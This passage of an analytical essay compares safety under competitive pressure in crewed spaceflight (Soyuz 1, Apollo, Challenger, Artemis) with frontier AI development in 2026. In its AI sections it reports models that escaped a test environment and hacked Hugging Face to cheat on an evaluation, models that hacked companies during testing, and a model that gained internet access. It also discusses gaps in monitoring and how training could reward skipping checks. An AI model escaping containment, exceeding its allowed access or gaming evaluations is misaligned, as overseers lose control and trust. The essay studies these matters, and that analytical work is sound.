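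### Soyuz 1

The Soviet programme had much clearer warnings. Engineers began testing the first Soyuz on the ground in May 1966 and expected to finish in thirty days, but they needed four months and found 2,123 defects. Two of seven parachute drops failed. Siddiqi also describes three attempts to fly the ship without a crew.

| Attempt | What went wrong | Could a crew have survived? |
|---|---|---|
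| November 1966 | The ship lost the fuel for its main steering thrusters, came down off course and blew itself up | Several officials thought a pilot could have saved it |
| December 1966 | The engines shut down at launch; the escape system fired later and started a fire, killing a man on the ground | Probably, since the capsule landed safely |
| February 1967 | The ship could not turn its solar panels to the Sun, and a hole burned through its base on the way down | No, because the cabin would have lost its air and the crew would have had no spacesuits |

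Vasily Mishin, who had taken over after Korolev's death in 1966, consulted the specialists for each system. Most of them recommended sending a crew, though an outsider would have expected another uncrewed flight. They argued that a pilot could have worked around many of the failures by hand. One department head, Ivan Prudnikov, objected that the strengthened heat shield needed more testing. The plan was also much more ambitious than a test flight, with two ships docking and two cosmonauts climbing from one to the other in open space.

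Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. One solar panel stayed shut and two of the three systems for pointing the ship failed, so officials cancelled the second launch. Komarov lined up the ship by hand, using a procedure no cosmonaut had practised, and brought it out of orbit. The main parachute then failed to open and the reserve did not inflate. He died when the capsule hit the ground at 35 to 40 metres a second. The heat shield that had worried Prudnikov seems to have held.

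Popular accounts often say that the leadership ignored explicit warnings. After emigrating, one engineer repeated a rumour that Mishin himself had objected to the launch. In 1990, however, Mishin complained that officials had always hurried him but insisted that no specialist would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system.

According to another story, Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space and Komarov's backup, helped to write a memo listing 203 faults that nobody dared show to the leadership. This story rests mainly on the recollections of a former KGB officer in *Starman*, a 1998 biography of Gagarin. Tales that Komarov died cursing the people who sent him also conflict with Siddiqi's account, in which Komarov's last messages sounded calm.

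Kamanin's diary is better evidence of what people knew. A week before the launch, he wrote that he was not confident of success but had no strong grounds to object. In March, he had told Warsaw Radio that the Soviet programme was free of haste, and implied that haste had killed the Apollo crew.

The influence of May Day, a week after the flight, is hard to separate from that of competition with the Americans. Siddiqi thinks officials probably timed the flight with the holiday in mind, but he attributes the decision mainly to the Soviet lag. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions.

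By April 1967, however, the Apollo fire had grounded the Americans, so a delay for another Soviet uncrewed test was unlikely to let them extend their lead. Either the holiday mattered more than Siddiqi allows, or the officials were responding to flights the Americans had already made. An organisation that is behind and responding to a rival's past achievements stays under pressure even when the rival stops.

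### How NASA slowed down and then sped up

NASA flew no astronauts for more than twenty months after the fire. It removed much of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outwards and changed the cabin's atmosphere for ground tests, as BTW Media's *Apollo 1 cabin atmosphere test configuration crew safety accountability* recounts. Engineers tested the changes by setting fire to full-scale mock-ups. NASA (1968) told the Senate that it had reviewed the spacecraft, the entire programme and its management.

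NASA could stop crewed flights for a redesign in the middle of a race partly because Kennedy's deadline was still almost three years away. It could also keep testing the Moon rocket and the lunar lander without people aboard. A second fire would have delayed the programme far more than a redesign, and might have ended it, so the safety work, unusually, also helped the schedule.

NASA was also lucky that the Soviet Union stopped its own crewed flights for eighteen months after Komarov's death, so the American delay hurt NASA's position in the race much less than it might have. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors slow down because each can see the other slowing down. Here, two separate accidents had much the same effect.

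Once flights resumed, NASA took one of its biggest risks. It had planned to test the lunar lander in Earth orbit on Apollo 8, but the lander was late. In August 1968 George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the crew into orbit around the Moon without it. American intelligence had warned that cosmonauts might fly round the Moon by the end of the year, and in September an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5, did so and returned to Earth.

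Competition with the Soviet Union helped make Low's proposal attractive, but he made it before Zond 5 flew. The lander was late and the end-of-1969 deadline was approaching, so NASA would have had reason to change the plan even without any Soviet flights.

Before Apollo 8, the Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, both times without a crew. On the second flight it shook violently, two engines stopped early and another failed to restart. Engineers tested their repairs on the ground, and the rocket's next flight was Apollo 8, with three astronauts aboard. Apollo 8 also flew without a lander, so it had no second large engine as a backup. The crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion in 1970 by using their lander's engine.

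NASA kept other safeguards. Apollo 7 tested the redesigned capsule in Earth orbit for eleven days in October, and NASA waited for the results before committing Apollo 8 to the Moon. On the way out, Apollo 8's crew followed a path that would have swung them back towards Earth if the engine had failed to fire. Once they were in lunar orbit, however, they needed the engine to get home. It worked, and they returned on 27 December.

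The Soviet Union was more careful that autumn. In November Zond 6 lost cabin pressure on its way home from the Moon and crashed, and the next Zond flew without cosmonauts. Both sides had rebuilt some of their safety margin, but the Americans had a spacecraft that had just flown a crew successfully.

### Challenger

The race to the Moon was long over when the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people. A rubber seal in one of its boosters had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

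The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of Challenger, also criticised the schedule. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, although it had managed only nine in 1985. Two probes were due to leave for Jupiter in May 1986, and the positions of the planets allowed only a short launch window. The pressure came mostly from deadlines and promises, as it would before the loss of Columbia. Hot gas had also damaged the booster seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept the damage.

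The case did involve some competition. NASA was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to sell satellite launches, and the commission thought Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. But NASA was not racing a rival shuttle that would have flown first if it had waited for a warmer day.

The popular idea of an ignored warning fits Challenger much better than Soyuz 1. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger in the cold because they were worried about the seals, which then failed.

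### What famous accidents leave out

Much of what people know about hurried spacecraft comes from investigations of fatal accidents. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* recounts that after the Apollo fire, the Board's members sifted the ash, checked every wire and questioned almost everyone who knew anything about the accident. Gemini capsules that came home safely were not examined this way. Without comparable counts from successful spacecraft, it is hard to say whether 113 unfinished changes was an unusually high number. In NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, the Board worried that people would read its description of the defects as an indictment of all crewed flight.

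A set of accidents can be misleading about whether rushing is dangerous. If nine in ten crewed flights were rushed and rushing had no effect on safety, there would still be a 73 per cent chance that three accidents all happened on rushed flights.

Hindsight also affects how we read the documents. In August 1964 Kamanin listed his worries about Voskhod, including the missing escape system and the cramped cabin, and its crew returned safely. His later doubts about Soyuz 1 were less specific, but they now look prophetic.

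Including successes such as Voskhod 1 and Apollo 8 helps only a little, because even if one in five such gambles ended in disaster, two in a row would succeed 64 per cent of the time.

### Racing back to the Moon

The current lunar programmes avoid part of this problem because people can examine the decisions before they know how the flights turn out. The United States, through its Artemis programme, and China both aim to land people on the Moon before 2030. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire, scrutinises NASA's plans.

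NASA's safety panel has objected for years to how many things the agency planned to do for the first time on a single landing mission. In December 2025 it recommended that NASA re-examine the mission's objectives (ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*). Earlier that year, one member had said that SpaceX's lunar lander could be "years late" for a 2027 landing (Gizmodo's *SpaceX's Starship lunar lander could be years late, NASA safety panel warns*).

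NASA then changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit with one or both of the commercial landers (Chandra, 2026, *Artemis Rewritten*). The landing moved to Artemis IV in 2028. The panel welcomed the change. NASA's decision shows that an agency can still add a test while it believes it is in a race.

Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that the panel was still worried in October 2026. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, and does not require the lander to take off and return to lunar orbit. Unless the companies do more than NASA requires, astronauts will be aboard the first time a lander makes that journey. The lander also has to refuel in space, which nobody has done with the very cold propellants it uses. Panel members had heard that this would take 22 launches, while SpaceX's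 chief executive, Elon Musk, put the number at six to eight.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, spoke about the programme the next day. Cowing (2026) published his prepared text in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*. Isaacman said the country was "very much in a new space race" and called it a delusion that "more time, more money, and flying less" make the work safer. His model was the nine months between the end of Apollo 7 and the landing of Apollo 11. Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026) reported that he also said NASA would not compromise safety.

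He has a point about flying less, since teams that seldom fly get little practice, and the panel itself wants missions at a steady pace. But Apollo's nine fast months came after NASA had spent twenty months rebuilding the capsule, and the attempt to fly the shuttle more often put pressure on the people who launched Challenger. The panel is also asking for particular tests, not for more time in general.

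Isaacman wants to land on the Moon before China does and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. In July he described the gap between the two countries' targets as "months, not years" (IANS's *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months* (2026)). If China doesn't land until the end of 2029, NASA could spend several more months on tests and still be first, but it would miss the January deadline. China may also land earlier, so an American official who waited would risk losing the race.

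Hurrying is not the only source of risk. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, an article on the panel's 2025 annual report, describes budget cuts that will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and commercial contracts that blur who is accountable for safety. Staff cuts can remove the people who would have noticed a fault, whether or not the agency has a rival.

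China says it will take the more cautious route. Wang Xiang, deputy chief designer of its crewed programme, said it would try to fly each mission without a crew before flying it with one. He said an uncrewed lander would rehearse as much of the mission as possible, including taking off from the Moon and docking again with the crew ship (David's *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (2026)). China has already carried out a landing and take-off test of the lander and two tests of the crew ship's escape system (Global Times' *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026)).

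These statements come from a programme with an interest in sounding careful, and it could drop the rehearsal if it falls behind schedule. Isaacman cites this rival programme as a reason to hurry, but for now the rival plans to make an uncrewed return from the Moon's surface before a crewed one, which NASA does not require of its own landers.

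## How AI developers act on their place in the race

The leading AI developers also describe themselves as being in a race, and several have stated in their safety frameworks how a rival's conduct could change their own precautions. A safety framework names the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed commitments to halt development among their common features.

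Requiring a safeguard on every model before release is an absolute objective. It becomes partly relative if the company may relax the requirement because a competitor has released a similar model without such a safeguard.

### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an explicit clause of this kind. The April 2025 version sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development.

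Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", to avoid what the framework calls a race to the bottom.

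The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The requirement to stay more protective prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn. But it also lets every other developer lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose one careless release creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding an independent risk of 1 per cent. Each of the five could call its own contribution negligible, but together they raise the total risk to about 14 per cent.

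In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore affect the decision even if no one invokes the clause or meets its conditions. The advisers only make recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In the US Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, the manager responsible for the schedule cannot relax a technical requirement.

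Other developers have had similar provisions. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some precautions depended partly on whether other developers adopted them. Meta's framework, published the same month, based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a new model could fall below the threshold if a comparable one was already on the market.

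In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Instead, it said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In Armstrong's model, too, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can maintain.

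These documents show that companies expect competition to affect how much risk they accept, but not that any company has used such a clause to release a less protected model. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its most capable model was nearly ready for release, it justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not mention a rival's.

### Time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the testing times alone how much each contributed.

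In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order under which AI developers would give the US government access to advanced models for 90 days before release. According to PPC Land, he delayed it after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI. Newsday reported that he postponed the signing because he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed in June shortened the period to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

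In this case, the decision-maker was thinking about rivals, and the government gave up an identifiable safety margin of 60 days of possible testing. However, the 90-day period appeared only in a draft of the order. Trump had abolished an earlier review when he returned to office, so the final order still gave government testers more time than they had before.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much testing the government does in those 30 days. In August the White House met the large AI companies to discuss the rules for reviewing models, but it did not publish the rules. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan (2026). In September a coalition of policy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

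More testing time helps only if testers are looking for the right problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on a task for a long time. When staff began using it, they saw kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed. Another month of the same tests might not have found them.

### Models used inside the company

A company can test a model thoroughly before release and still take risks with it before then. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during its test, and that Anthropic's models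 ran without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not say which ones.

Haste is one explanation, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives another, which is that the company had reduced the safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability. Testers cannot measure that ability if a model refuses to hack. Containing the model then depended on the barriers around the test and on people noticing if it got through them, and both failed.

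OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that before the incident it had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every case in which a model could use tools. Its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company competing for computing power has an obvious reason to avoid that increase, but OpenAI does not say that this was why its earlier monitoring was incomplete.

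OpenAI's rules also allowed the gap. Its April 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies only in some cases to models used solely inside the company.

A New York Times investigation comes closer to showing that managers knowingly accepted more risk. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If they did so because they feared falling behind, the case would resemble Jutland, where gun crews gave up protection to fire faster than the enemy. But they may also have thought the warnings were mistaken, or had an internal deadline to meet.

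### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI then slowed down on its own more than once while its competitors carried on, which simple models of a race do not predict.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Suspended staff access to the model designed for long tasks | Staff had seen failures that its tests had missed |
| August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and held back its largest training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be at the Critical level |
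| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward the results they want. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development because of safety concerns. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

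OpenAI held up Astra, a valuable product, because of a threshold it had set before anyone knew which model it would affect. Its framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so that it could work on safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking. OpenAI then paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

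However, OpenAI also decided for itself when the standard had been met. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also revising the framework at the time.

The delay's effect on safety is hard to judge. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training techniques, some of which it might have used even without the delay.

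The pauses may also have been a smaller sacrifice than they seem. By 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra and was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Training models and serving customers use the same kind of chips, so the pause that began nine days later may have freed some of them for customers, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason for pausing.

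Measures that outlast a pause are better evidence that a company has changed how much risk it accepts, because they burden every later project. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, the company had also proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any such training run.

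In August, OpenAI's pause did not lead its main rival, Anthropic, to pause too. Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It pointed to a 186-page risk report, which The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, or it may have been reluctant to lose its competitive position.

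### Calls to slow down together

In September the companies began to talk about slowing down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow the improvement of the most capable models. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

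In that analysis, Connor Martin says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. Martin says the companies proposed pacing instead of an indefinite pause because many people in the industry believe somebody will eventually build the technology whatever they do, so they hope only to gain enough time to make it safe.

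The leaders said their motives were about safety. Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). He accepted that pacing AI development would have drawbacks, but said that maintaining confidence in American AI companies would be worth them (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

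The companies' actions were more mixed. On 29 September, during its second pause, OpenAI announced a large set of products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life. Altman said the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. This does not prove that the calls for restraint were insincere, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma can want everyone to slow down and still go fast until the others do. But a joint slowdown would also suit any company that is ahead, because it would preserve the lead.

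OpenAI proposed a more specific arrangement on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The company said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. It suggested that the first check should be whether people can monitor the model well enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not say where the threshold should be or what evidence would be sufficient.

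OpenAI also decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, as a common measure of progress. Models of races differ on whether such openness reduces the danger. Without a binding agreement, rivals may use the scores to judge how hard they need to work.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agree to release better models more slowly, they are acting much like a cartel that limits production.

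Concern for safety is not necessarily a defence to an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price when bidding for work, arguing that price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this argument and ruled that a defence could not rest on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable.

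An AI company is free to slow down on its own, and competitors can generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all. But a company that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do the same may appear to be inviting them to collude.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

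The legal risk gives careful companies a reason to hesitate and reluctant ones an excuse. Guidance from regulators might weaken both. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November favoured such guidance but opposed a formal exemption. One worry is that companies could use an exemption to agree on matters that have little to do with safety, such as prices or which products to withhold.

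### The White House Accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls.

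The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These controls cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls are working. In the third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

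The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects no slowdown from it. It may still improve safety at a given speed, because if all the signatories spend similar amounts on controls, none falls behind another by doing so.

The accord's weakness is that a company could interpret the commitments loosely. Brokers had a similar worry about the US market access rule, though that rule had a regulator to enforce it. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The external auditor assesses the controls but cannot stop a training run.

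The auditors may also lack independence from the industry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports concerns about ties between AI companies and some evaluators, and about their shared investors and funders. She adds that it will be extremely difficult to review thousands of partly autonomous AI agents as they work.

Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. No Chinese company signed it. The text allows that its measures may later become law, which would bind developers that did not sign.

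### Does caution cost a company its place?

Some critics think competition will defeat any voluntary restraint. According to Mills, they argue that developers have to outpace competitors to earn a return on the money companies spend expanding AI, which Goldman Sachs expects to total more than $7 trillion over the next five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, goes further and doubts that anyone can scale AI safely. He wants the top companies to stop using their computing power to improve models.

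Others think the market rewards safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the signing of the accord that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". A firm that could lose customers or be liable for damages after an accident has a reason to be careful even if it is racing. This argument is most convincing for frequent, visible failures that affect customers, and weaker for a rare catastrophe whose cost would exceed everything the company owns.

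When the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Moonshot later let anyone download the model. It cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or take them back, so removing the material beforehand was one of the few precautions that could still work after release.

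Moonshot kept its place among developers of downloadable models despite sacrificing some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to attack computers. In early December the model ranked first among downloadable models on an index compiled by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. But most customers do not choose a model for its hacking ability, so Moonshot gave up little of what they were paying for. The model also remained much better at hacking than its predecessor. A precaution that made the model slower or worse at ordinary programming would be a harder test of whether a developer can hold back and keep its position.

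Governments may instead see being ahead in the race as a way of staying safe. The US government's 2025 AI plan was called *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The argument is that a hostile country with the most capable models could use them for cyberattacks or military advantage, so slowing the American programme would replace one danger with another.

If that is right, delay has a drawback that the shipyard example left out. But the argument supports having a lead, and a country that is comfortably ahead could use part of its lead for testing, as the US Navy did after Thresher sank. How much it can use depends on how far behind its rivals are and whether they can copy its work. A government that treats every month of delay as a danger will never use its lead for testing.

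### What a comparison would need

Every leading developer has rivals, so nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested its models, or how closely it would have monitored them, without competition. Some of its failures might have happened anyway, because it was running tests that few people had run before on models whose abilities were changing quickly.

Comparing companies by their disclosed pauses or incidents does not reliably show which is more careful. OpenAI has disclosed more pauses than Anthropic, which could mean that it is more careful, had more to fix or is more open. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, so it may find more misbehaviour even if its models behave better. Counting incidents would then make the company look less safe as its precautions improved.

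A more useful comparison would follow the same company over several models. If developers published how many days and how much computing power they used to test each model, researchers could see whether a company tested less when a rival was close behind. They would have to adjust for automated tests, which can do more in a day, and for how dangerous each model was. The pauses of 2026 are too few for this comparison, and they coincided with security incidents, a large advance in hacking ability and preparations to sell shares.

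If every developer had to give the government 30 days to review a model before release, researchers could also compare how long each company spent on testing before and after the rule. Companies that had tested for only a week because of their rivals should have little reason to object, since those rivals would have to wait too.

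## Whether AI agents take on the goal of winning

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for example by writing and running code. A company in a race may give agents much of the work its safety margin depends on, including testing. If the agents also took on the goal of beating the company's rivals, they might skip checks without being told to.

An agent could adopt the goal of winning because it was instructed to beat a rival, because its training rewarded winning, or because its user is competing with the users of other agents. In each case, a simpler explanation to rule out is that the agent is doing its task carelessly and would act the same way without a rival.

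### Telling a model that it is in a race

Pham and colleagues gave seven language models the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people, and kept the same caps of 10, 60 and 90 per cent on the winner's chance of a setback. Two copies of the same model played the rival companies.

In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People had chosen it 56 per cent of the time, so GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average. But people varied a great deal, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

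The models also responded differently to danger. The table shows how often five of them chose unsafe development over the whole race.

| Model | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5's play changed most with the cap. It played unsafe in nearly every round at the 10 per cent cap and in almost none at the 90 per cent cap. This is close to what two players would do if they wanted the highest combined score. In a nine-round race at the lowest cap, two players who are always unsafe can expect 61.2 points each, compared with 59 if both are always safe. At the highest cap, two always-unsafe players can expect only 6.8 each. A player set on winning would have had reason to play at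 least one unsafe round even at the highest cap, because one is enough to beat a rival who is always safe.

To find out what the players were responding to, Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the state of the race. The rival's previous move accounted for about half the weight in predicting the choices of people and of Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano it accounted for only 4 per cent, and the gap between the two players had the most weight. These are correlations, but they make it unlikely that the AI models all race for the same reason.

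Instructions made a much larger difference. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the models that played with all six descriptions, switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. They also wrote a description of an executive who believes firms succeed only at each other's expense, which is closer to an order to win, but they report results only for the descriptions about risk.

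This experiment, like the original one with people, had no version without a rival. It therefore shows that models can behave recklessly in a race, but not whether competition caused that behaviour.

### Whether the models understood the game

A model can give a valid answer in every round without tracking the score. Pham and colleagues checked for this with questions about the game, but they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven models.

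It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round without a mistake. It correctly worked out the current state of the race from earlier events 37 per cent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The seven newer models may well have done better, but without the same check it is hard to know whether they were weighing the risk or following a simpler rule.

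Changes that left the game itself the same could also affect how a model played. In one test, the researchers added a card showing how each choice would affect that round's payoff, progress and risk. Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the estimates were imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference. The players' average payoff barely changed.

In another test, the Qwen model chose between the letters P and Q instead of "safe" and "unsafe", and the researchers told the story of the race in several ways. Six of the stories changed how the model played, by up to 34 percentage points compared with a plain description of the rules, but only when P meant safe. The model had failed a test of whether it understood this version, so its choices are probably weak evidence of its attitude to winning.

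A company that wants to know whether its own agents will cut corners would therefore need to repeat the test with differently worded prompts, and check separately that the agents can correctly identify what they stand to gain and lose.

### Beating a rival and beating the average

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then encourages the attempts that scored above the group's average and discourages those below it.

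Although training compares each attempt with the average score, one attempt's success does not lower another's score, as it would in a tournament. The average is only a reference point, and subtracting it does not change which behaviour scores highest in the long run.

The gamble from the theory of contests yields 11 units four times in five and otherwise nothing. It usually beats a safe plan that yields 10, but it averages only 8.8. Training discourages the gamble if the grader scores attempts by their output and training subtracts the group's average, but encourages it if the reward is 1 for beating another attempt and 0 for losing to it.

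GRPO usually has a further step that blurs this distinction. It divides each attempt's distance from the average by the spread of the group's scores. If one attempt gambles and all the others play safe, the gamble then gets as much credit for finishing 1 unit ahead as it gets blame for finishing 10 units behind. It finishes ahead more often than behind, so training encourages it, as a contest would, and a model could learn to take bad gambles without ever having had a rival. The distortion fades in very large groups where many attempts gamble, because some of them will fail and the size of their losses will count again.

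Training can also spread behaviour that the grader never rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, the equation says that a trait becomes more common if those who have it tend to do better:

change in how common a trait is = covariance between the trait and success

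In a small simulation trained with GRPO, reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers made an unrelated trait appear alongside either high-quality or low-quality actions. The trait became more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality. It could not become more common if no attempt displayed it.

By the same reasoning, a model doesn't need to care about winning to learn either to skip checks or to be thorough. It would learn to skip checks if the attempts that skipped them tended to score higher, perhaps because they finished within a time limit. It would learn to be thorough if the grader caught enough of the mistakes that skipping checks caused.

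### Training on an audience's choice

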